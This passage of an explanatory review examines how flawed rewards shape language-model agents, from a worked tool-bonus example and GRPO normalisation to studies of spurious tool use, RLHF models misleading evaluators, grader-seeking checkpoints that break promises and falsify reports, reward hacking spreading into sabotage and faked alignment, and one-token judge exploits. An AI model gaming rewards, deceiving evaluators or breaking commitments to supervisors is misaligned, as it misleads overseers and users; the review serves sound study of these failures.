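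Suppose the agent starts with 50% genuine searches, 10% empty calls and 40% no calls. Only differences in reward matter, so each reward can be measured from the empty call's 0.68. At *T* = 200, the weights are

- genuine search: 0.5 × exp(−0.03 × 200) = 0.5 × exp(−6) ≈ 0.0012
- empty call: 0.1 × exp(0) = 0.1
- no call: 0.4 × exp(−0.08 × 200) = 0.4 × exp(−16) ≈ 0.00000005

Dividing each by their total, 0.1012, shows that empty calls make up 98.8% of rollouts and genuine searches 1.2%. The same calculation at smaller values of *T* gives the intermediate shares.

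| *T* | Genuine search | Empty call | No call | Mean reward | Rollouts with a call | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 0.633 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| 25 | 60.5% | 25.6% | 13.9% | 0.651 | 86.1% | 69.1% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 45.7% | 3.3% | 0.662 | 96.7% | 67.6% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 80.0% | 0.1% | 0.674 | 99.9% | 63.0% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.680 | 100.0% | 60.2% |

Reward and tool use rise throughout. Accuracy also rises at first, because the bonus shifts some rollouts from answering without a call to making one, and some of these new calls are genuine searches. Accuracy peaks near *T* = 24, then falls as empty calls replace genuine ones. A developer who checked accuracy only at *T* = 25 would conclude that the bonus had worked.

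Accuracy would also have ended near 60% without the bonus, because answering from memory would have taken over. The bonus makes the failure harder to notice, since the developer would have spotted an agent that never searched, but this one searches every time. Removing the bonus at *T* = 25 and continuing to train would not preserve the gain, because the original rewards would again favour answering from memory. Phasing out the bonus, as Kimi K2.5's developers did with theirs, could work here only if practice had meanwhile made genuine searches more accurate or made them require less effort.

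Real training follows the exponential rule only roughly. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that only some reinforcement-learning methods have this form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives a related equation and reports that predictions of how common a behaviour would become were more accurate when they used both its starting share and its reward advantage. In that derivation, a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch in proportion to its share of rollouts multiplied by its advantage, so rare behaviours spread more slowly at first. In the example, genuine searches start 0.017 above the mean reward and empty calls 0.047 above it. Multiplied by their shares, these advantages become 0.0085 and 0.0047, so genuine searches would at first spread faster than empty calls, and empty calls would take over later than under the exponential rule.

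### Paying only for correct answers

The developer could give the bonus only when the rollout contains a call and the answer is correct. With a bonus of *c*, a genuine search earns 0.55 + 0.75*c* and an empty call earns 0.58 + 0.60*c*, so the genuine search earns more only if *c* exceeds 0.20. At a bonus of 0.10, an empty call still earns the most, at 0.64, compared with 0.625 for a genuine search and 0.60 for no call. At 0.30, a genuine search earns 0.775 and an empty call earns 0.76.

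The bonus has to be this large because the agent also collects it for making an empty call on the 60% of questions it can answer from memory. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that in real runs on image tasks, a bonus of this kind raised tool use from about 20% of rollouts to 100%, with a modest gain in accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that such a bonus increased both the benefit and the harm from calls.

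### Paying for what the search contributed

A more direct remedy is to multiply a bonus *b* by the accuracy gained from the tool's result. That gain is 0.15 for a genuine search and zero for an empty call, so the three rewards are 0.55 + 0.15*b*, 0.58 and 0.60. The genuine search earns the most only when *b* exceeds one third. At *b* = 0.5, it earns 0.625.

Raising the reward for every correct answer from 1 to 1 + *b* would rank the strategies the same way, because it adds 0.75*b* to a genuine search and 0.60*b* to each of the others. The remedy therefore works in this example by giving accuracy more weight relative to effort. In real training, measuring the tool's contribution also makes it possible to credit the specific call that helped.

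The measurement is difficult. *TACO* (2026) takes the outcome after the call and subtracts the outcome when the model must answer just before it, so a call has a positive value if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a negative value if it does the reverse. Rewarding the improvements without penalizing the spoiled answers would bring back the original problem. Suppose the answers with and without the call are independent draws. An empty call then seems to help whenever the first answer is wrong and the second happens to be right, which occurs 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, against 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% for a genuine search. Most of the bonus would reward luck, and *b* would have to exceed 0.5 before genuine searches came out ahead.

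The difference that *TACO* computes also includes the value of any extra reasoning after the call, as the paper acknowledges. If the agent thinks again after an empty call and corrects itself, the call gets the credit. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, separate these effects for agents that crop and zoom into images. They measure the correct answer's probability from the same point under three conditions, with the agent answering immediately, after the real crop, or after random crops of the same size. A call's credit is the smaller of the real crop's gains over the other two conditions, and the call gets it only if the final answer is correct and the gain exceeds a noise threshold. All other calls receive a penalty of 0.05. Before reinforcement learning, only 10% to 12% of the agent's calls were both needed and used. Afterward, 31% to 36% of calls still failed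 the test, the lowest rate among the agents compared.

A random crop is a natural stand-in for an uninformative result. A search engine has no obvious equivalent, because an irrelevant page may confuse the agent or contain a useful hint. Peng and colleagues restrict their method to cropping because they lack such a reference for other tools.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses a less compute-intensive comparison between the attempts at a question that called a tool and those that did not. It adjusts the credit for the choice to call based on the difference in average reward between the two groups, and shrinks the adjustment when either group is small. Applied to accuracy at the start of the example, where attempts with a call are right 72.5% of the time and the rest 60%, the method would credit calling for the 12.5-point difference. Genuine and empty calls would receive equal credit,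 as they do with the flat bonus, because the method does not assess whether the agent uses the result.

Cui and colleagues reward only correct answers, with no bonus for tool use, and choose training questions that the agent gets wrong for lack of evidence. Splitting the example's questions into two groups shows why this choice matters. Suppose that on a quarter of the questions the agent is never right from memory and is right 60% of the time after a search, while on the rest it is right 80% of the time either way. Average accuracy is still 60% from memory and 75% with search. An agent that can tell the two groups apart gets an average reward of 0.40 by searching on the first group and 0.80 by answering the rest from memory. Its overall average reward is 0.70, and it is right 75% of the time without any bonus. Adding the flat bonus would leave accuracy unchanged and add an empty call to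 every question that needs no search. The fall in accuracy in the original example therefore depends on the agent using one strategy for all questions.

Selecting questions can lead a model to overuse tools. When Cui and colleagues gave questions where a tool could correct a wrong answer four times their usual weight at the start of reinforcement learning, the model called a tool on 98.1% of test questions, and on a text-reading benchmark the calls did more harm than good.

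### How GRPO enlarges a small bonus

The calculations so far treat a bonus of 0.10 as a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Much agent training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not preserve that proportion because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

For each token the model wrote in attempt *i*, which has advantage *Aᵢ*, let *ρ* be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training maximises the average of

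*min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)*,

where the clip function holds *ρ* within *ε* of 1. Once a token's probability has moved that far in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further brings no more benefit. Clipping limits the size of an update, but the advantages determine which behaviour it strengthens.

Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, but four include a call and earn the 0.10 bonus. Ignoring effort costs, the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the callers and −1 for the others. In a group with four right answers, four wrong ones and no bonus, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which again gives advantages of +1 and −1. The update therefore favours calling over not calling as strongly as it favours right answers over wrong ones. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 would hardly change the advantages.

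The bonus matters much less in a group with both right and wrong answers. If half the attempts are right, and half of each kind include a call, the standard deviation is about 0.50. The bonus then separates callers from the rest by 0.2, compared with 2 in the group of wrong answers. If a quarter of all groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, those groups supply about 77% of the push towards calling. A quarter is plausible, since the mid-sized model in Agent World Model's training never solved 23.7% of its tasks.

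Giving the bonus only for correct answers removes the effect in groups where every answer is wrong, because none of them receives it. The effect remains at full strength in groups where every answer is right, and these tend to come from easy questions, where searching is least useful.

Penalties are enlarged in the same way. Peng and colleagues prove that the size of the penalty per call doesn't affect the advantage when all attempts in a group are correct, none contains a useful call, and they differ in how many useless calls they make. Halving the penalty would make no difference in those groups.

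### Removing or splitting the division

The obvious fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO and the model DeepSeek-V3.2 do this to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. The callers' advantage in the group of wrong answers then falls to 0.05, compared with 0.5 for right answers in the evenly split group.

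When Liu, Dong and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, the model never learned the required format. Averaged over five runs, 0% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO, while its accuracy was about the same (29.3% and 30.2%). They attribute the failure to unstable training. The scales of the rewards may also have contributed, because the format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. Dividing by the spread enlarges unwanted bonuses, but it may also make a model learn from small rewards that the developer does want.

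Their own method, GDPO, divides each reward by its own spread before adding them up, then rescales the totals across the whole batch. They designed it to fix a different fault in GRPO. With two attempts and two rewards of 0 or 1, if one attempt earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before rescaling them gives the same advantage to different mixtures with the same total. *Decomposer* (2026) adds that the reward with the greatest variance can dominate the total even when the developer has given the others substantial weight.

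*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) recommends dividing each reward separately because an easy format reward reaches its maximum early and then dominates the total. That explanation is incomplete. Subtracting the mean removes any reward that every attempt earns, so an easy reward can dominate only while some attempts still miss it.

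Separate division can make a tool bonus stronger if the developer applies its weight before the division rather than after. Dividing a bonus of 0.10 by its own spread cancels the 0.10, so calling the tool would count as much as being right in every mixed group. Peng and colleagues instead divide only the correctness reward, subtract the mean from the tool bonus, and drop the bonus when every answer is wrong. The table shows the difference in advantage that each factor produces under each method, before any rescaling across the batch, for a 0.10 bonus when half the attempts include a call.

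| Method | Call or no call, all answers wrong | Call or no call, half right | Call or no call, all right | Right or wrong, half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GRPO without division | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Separate division, bonus weighted 0.10 afterwards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Only correctness divided | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

In tool-calling tests, GDPO raised the small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. But Liu, Dong and colleagues found that adjusting reward weights alone could not make a model prioritize a hard goal over an easy one. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Rewarding short answers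 only when they were correct had a larger effect. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this change raised accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the model's 55.4% before training.

A bonus can reward the wrong behaviour even when it stays at its intended size. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) added a bonus for tool calls after the normalisation step, so the division could not enlarge it. Within 23 training steps, a spreadsheet agent's tool-use rate rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but its accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve.

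## Experiments that train agents on a misleading reward

The agent in the worked example learned to make empty calls because a bonus rewarded them. An agent can also learn to make them when only correct answers are rewarded, if its training questions contain a misleading pattern. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted such a pattern in *Spurious Tool Use*. Researchers who choose the flaw can train a second agent without it and attribute the difference between the two agents to the flaw, a comparison that accidental flaws in real training runs rarely allow.

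### A label that sets off searches

The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematical problems, which usually call for code. The researchers added a cue to every question of one kind. In one run, each factual question began with a line naming "WEB_INDEX_742" as its source. In others, the cue was the tag "REFERENCE" or an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

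After 30 steps of GRPO, the researchers gave the agent the same math problems with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched.

| Cue on the factual training questions | Hard problems (DeepMath): searches with / without cue | School problems (GSM8K): searches with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Source line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

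The largest rise was 39.2 percentage points. Adding a cue to the test raised searches by at most 1.8 points for an agent trained on the same questions without cues, and by at most 0.4 points for the untrained model.

During training the agent never saw the cue on a mathematical problem, so the training never directly reinforced this behaviour. It rewarded searching on factual questions, all of which carried the cue, and the agent extended the habit to any question with the cue. A check of final answers could easily miss this, because the source line produced the largest rise in searches, yet accuracy on the school problems was only 1.4 points lower with it. The answer tags lowered accuracy on those problems more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Searches can't explain all of that 11.8-point drop, because the agent searched on only 9.5% of the problems.

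Cues that suggest code had no comparable effect. The researchers attached a notebook header, the first line of a Unix script or the tag "CODE" to the mathematical problems, then looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest rise in such calls was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points on the same test for an agent trained without cues.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, concluding that a cue becomes attached only to a tool that the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical problems stayed between 45% and 50%. However, on test questions without cues, the untrained model correctly answered 58% of the hard mathematical problems and 25% of the factual questions. After training without cues, it answered 56% and 55%. The agent therefore ended up about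 equally good at both, but training had improved only its performance on the factual questions. A cue may instead become attached to whatever behaviour training is strengthening at the time. Training an agent that already searched well would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

The code cues might also have been too weak to trigger anything, so the researchers swapped the cues. When code cues were placed on the factual questions, where the agent was learning to search, they raised searches on mathematical problems by at most 3.5 points. When search cues were placed on the mathematical problems, they raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 2.2 points. The meaning of the cue therefore matters a great deal. The model presumably already associated a word like "reference" with looking things up, and training strengthened that association. No run combined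 a code cue with improving use of code, so the claim that learning is necessary rests on comparing two tasks that also differ in other ways.

The pattern also had to be strong for the cue to raise searches. In the runs with answer tags, the researchers varied the share of cue-bearing questions that were factual. The cue raised searches on the hard problems by 21.7 points when that share was 100%, by 12.1 points at 90% and by 11.7 points at 80%, but did not raise them at 70%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

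To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. GPT-5 Nano judges from the question and the tool's name and input whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. If so, the agent loses 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, the cue raised searches on mathematical problems by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on those problems was usually higher than that of agents trained without cues, and at worst 3.8 points lower.

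The published results for the penalty cover only mathematical problems, which almost never need a search, so they don't show whether the agent still searches when it should. A judge that is too strict could discourage useful calls. In the worked example, a genuine search raises accuracy by 15 points, and a judge that wrongly flagged 30% of genuine searches would cancel that gain, because the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The judge also doesn't receive the tool's result or the final answer, so it doesn't penalize an agent that makes a necessary search and ignores the result.

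### Training on human approval

In a better-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model on people's approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot. They wanted to study standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and did not deliberately plant a fault.

One model with 7 billion parameters read questions about long stories, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers rewarded it using a second model, trained either on people's judgements of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. Another model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

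The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers about stories and ten students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and did not know whether it was written before or after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
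| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions the model missed doesn't affect that column. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

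Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test the evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program, but only the earlier version's program failed the evaluator's first test. As a control, the researchers trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

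Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reproduced part of the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They found a likely cause in the published code, which cut the model's input to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all.

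The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could depend only on how convincing its argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original set-up. The missing text thus explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but not why its accuracy originally fell.

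The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

The evaluators' error rates still show that people found the trained models' wrong answers more convincing, but the story results are weak evidence about standard training. They resemble the 2017 robot hand result, where evaluators lacked the view they needed. The programming result has fewer problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. The reward was for passing two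 simple tests, an obvious proxy, and training produced programs that were good at passing simple tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Such results don't show whether a model has learned particular tricks or a general tendency to do what its grader rewards. Behaviour in training can't show which, because a model that follows the grader acts like one that follows its developers as long as the grader and the developers agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these two kinds of model by changing a model's beliefs about the grader while leaving the original reward unchanged.

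The researchers wrote two opposite versions of a set of synthetic documents, thousands in all, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained one copy of a model on each version. In the first version, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second version reverses these preferences. If *R₁* is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and *R₂* is how often the second does, *R₁ − R₂* is positive when the model favors the style the grader rewards. For most comparisons, they used the difference in log-odds, which remains informative when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

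The documents must mention both parties because models otherwise assume that the two share preferences. In a preliminary experiment, the documents described only EU law as favoring comprehensions. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it used comprehensions.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify which of these each version was trained to please. It did so for the grader and the leadership on all four coding evaluations. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of them, though less than the original model had before training.

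The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. On two of the four main evaluations, the trend was small and varied with the opposing party.

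The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the coding task only by using that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

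The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it was given any documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. The belief that the grader rewards task completion hardly changed the checkpoint's behaviour, which would make sense if it already assumed such a grader, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

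These results agree with the theoretical prediction that reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking. The researchers couldn't identify which rewards caused the trend, because they had no second o3 run with different rewards. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

### How far a rewarded shortcut spreads

An agent that learns one shortcut may also change in ways that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents or instructions to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and try to sabotage code.

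After ordinary safety training on chat-like requests, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable removed the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. How the model interprets a shortcut therefore seems to affect what else it learns. The remedy may depend on how developers deliver the message, since Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training a model on documents that present cheating as acceptable did not prevent misalignment once it had learned to cheat.

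Measuring spread requires a control, because ordinary training can have side effects too. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) included one in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, to follow a written constitution whose rules included honesty and never gaming an evaluation. They trained one model, the authority model, on a version that gave the constitution's authority as the reason for its rules, and another, the interests model, on a version that derived most of the rules from American interests.

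The researchers then trained both models, and the original gpt-oss-20b, on coding tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. In some, the agent could see and edit the test cases. Each run contained 16,000 rollouts. As a control, they trained the authority and interests models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the test files before grading so that editing them brought no benefit.

They measured cheating with coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after training on the hackable tasks. The authority model reached 52%, compared with 0.5% after ordinary coding training, and the interests model reached 13%, compared with 6.4%. On a second set, based on bugs in real software, ordinary training reduced cheating in both of these models. Coding practice alone therefore doesn't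 explain most of the increase, though the comparison is imperfect because the hackable training also included other kinds of coding task.

The results for lying were different, because the rate rose after both hackable and ordinary coding tasks. On questions that pressured the model to state something it believed false, the authority model lied 18.6% of the time before either kind of training, 29.4% after the hackable tasks and 25.2% after the ordinary ones. The interests model started at 18.2% and rose to 20.0% after the hackable tasks and 22.7% after the ordinary ones. Comparing the models only before and after hackable training would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the reward caused the whole increase, when most of it also occurs after ordinary training.

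In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, serious misalignment in answers to general questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found broad misbehaviour. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. MacDiarmid and colleagues started from a pretrained model and told it about cheating, while Khursheed and colleagues used a smaller model that its developer had already trained to behave as an assistant.

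What the models had learned from the constitution also carried over only partly. After training on the hackable tasks, the authority and interests models still cheated about half as often as the original model on single-turn requests that included an exploitable scoring method. Most of these requests were for ordinary text. Khursheed and colleagues tried to strengthen this resistance by mixing questions about the constitution into the coding training, so that they accounted for about a quarter of the text the model generated. The two models then cheated on the single-turn requests 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead, but cheating on the coding problems didn't fall. As in the work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, good behaviour learned in conversation had little effect on agentic tasks.

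In another experiment in the paper, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests when the user claimed to be one of its graders, and penalised it for answering them without that claim. Midway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to up to a third of requests without the claim. By the end, that share had fallen below 1%, presumably because training kept penalising those answers, while the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the claim. A reward that is flawed by accident may not come with examples that limit the behaviour's spread in this way. The experiment was a single run with a deliberately artificial reward.

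Højmark and colleagues looked for a more general change in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Training to cheat increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred list style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Both models had therefore become more responsive to what they believed the grader wanted, even in a matter of style unrelated to cheating.

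### Whether capability makes exploitation worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards and examined how exploitation changes with capability. The agents acted in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in a video game. The researchers made them more capable with larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions or more accurate observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

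In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged into the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped the car before it joined. This kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving quickly but left the agent's car stuck.

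In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based grid worlds. Each world had an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In a boat race, the models were meant to complete laps, but the observed reward was given for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single tile. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, while completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50.

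The untrained models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap, so training had produced the exploit. The models found the loop at once and never completed a lap, so training had no completed laps to reinforce. In another grid world, a method that assigns credit to individual steps made no difference for the same reason, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

In that second world, the observed reward penalized a shortcut only when a supervisor was present, while the hidden score always penalized it. Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures, but the gap between them was about 15 for both models. Çağatan and Zhao ran the largest model only a few times and stopped some of those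 runs early. Their prompts also didn't state the goal, so some of the failures may reflect an unclear task.

Both sets of results make sense if the effect of capability depends on how hard the exploit is to find compared with the intended behaviour. It took a larger network to discover stopping the car on the motorway ramp, so exploitation increased with size. The loop in the boat race was easy for every model to find, so extra capability could have helped only by making a full lap more likely during training.

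### From planted flaws to accidental ones

Experiments with planted flaws can show that a reward can cause a behaviour, but not how often such flaws occur in real training. Researchers usually make the flaw strong so that a short experiment can detect its effect. Yang and colleagues put the cue on every factual question, and the effect disappeared when 30% of the questions with the cue were mathematical. Nobody has measured how many real training sets contain patterns strong enough to produce the effect. Khursheed and colleagues made every coding environment in their hackable training open to cheating, whereas a developer may have only a few faulty environments among thousands.

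These experiments also show little about how easily agents find flaws on their own. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model about ways to cheat before training began, so it had much less to discover. In a real run, an agent might never find the flaw, or it might find one that no researcher would have thought to plant. Researchers also choose flaws whose effects they can measure, for example by counting searches on a mathematical problem. A developer facing an accidental flaw doesn't know which cue to remove or which behaviour to count.

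The dispute over the story experiment shows that this can happen even in a study of misleading rewards. The paper did not report that its code cut most of each story from the model's input and left the story out of the reward model's input. The reward rose during training as expected, and Chandna and colleagues looked for a fault only because the model kept choosing the same letter.

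## Training runs whose rewards failed, and the repairs

ScienceOne AI trained a scientific model to answer questions about charts, microscope pictures and other images. While reasoning, the model can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image, then examine the result. According to *S1-VL* (2026), the first reward for this skill taught the model to stop writing this code altogether.

### A perfect score for not using the tool

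The original reward was

*R = 0.5a + 0.3c + 0.2e*.

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *c* measures consistency and *e* measures efficient tool use. To discourage repeated cropping, the developers gave *e* its full value for zero or one call and reduced it with each further call. The consistency score averaged two verdicts from a judge model, on whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last crop contained enough to answer the question. The judge skipped the second verdict for attempts without a crop, so those attempts could get a high consistency score more easily.

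The developers found that the model had settled on never calling the tool. They changed the reward to

*R = 0.5a + 0.3c + 0.1e + 0.1b*,

where *b* is 1 if the model calls the tool at least once. They also changed *e* to 0 for no calls, 1 for one call, and *½(1 + cos((n − 1)π/7))* for *n* calls, up to a maximum of eight. A malformed attempt gets −1 whatever else it contains.

The formulas give these totals for a correct answer with sound reasoning, if the consistency score of an attempt without a crop depends on the reasoning alone:

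| Attempt | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the original reward, calling the tool could at best earn as much as not calling it, and any bad crop earned less. Under the revised reward, even a useless crop earns 0.05 more than no crop. The model could earn even more by cropping the entire image, since that contains everything the answer requires. The repair removes the incentive to avoid the tool but rewards empty calls, much like the flat bonus in the worked example.

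The evidence for the repair is a plot of reward during training, which is steadier under the new formula. The two formulas reward different things, so the plot can't show whether the model now uses the tool well. The developers did not compare accuracy under the two rewards, and accuracy can rise even as tool use disappears. This final stage of training, with the revised reward, raised the score on a test of high-resolution images from 86.4 to 91.4, but the original reward might have produced some of that gain too.

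ScienceOne AI's researchers knew that excessive tool use does harm. In an earlier stage, they had trained the model on worked examples, after converting those with unhelpful image operations to text only. When they skipped this conversion, the model called the tool needlessly, and its score on classifying galaxies fell from 42.5 to 34.7. The final stage drew its questions from the filtered examples, so a bonus for calling the tool was less risky there than it would have been on arbitrary questions. The galaxy score was 51.5 with the final stage and 49.6 without it.

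The paper leaves some doubt about which reward the developers used. According to the text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, but the formula doesn't include this rule, so a wrong answer with one call and a perfect consistency score would earn 0.5. A summary table also still gives full marks for efficiency to an attempt with no calls, as the original reward did.

### A judge that accepted an opening line

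Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a more complete failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions with known answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model received each question, the reference answer and the trained model's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference answer, replying yes or no. A yes earned a reward of 1.

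The researchers noticed a problem when responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training and the divergence from the starting model surged. They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its entire response to 94.3% of them was "Thought Process:", and most of the other responses were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

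Models often begin a real solution with such a phrase, so this exploit was probably easy to find. The model only had to stop early. The run included a penalty for diverging from the starting model, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, including single punctuation marks, a blank space and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table gives the rate at which each judge wrongly accepted these responses, averaged over five sets of questions, and its highest rate for any one response on any one set.

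| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| 7-billion Qwen, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added counterexamples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

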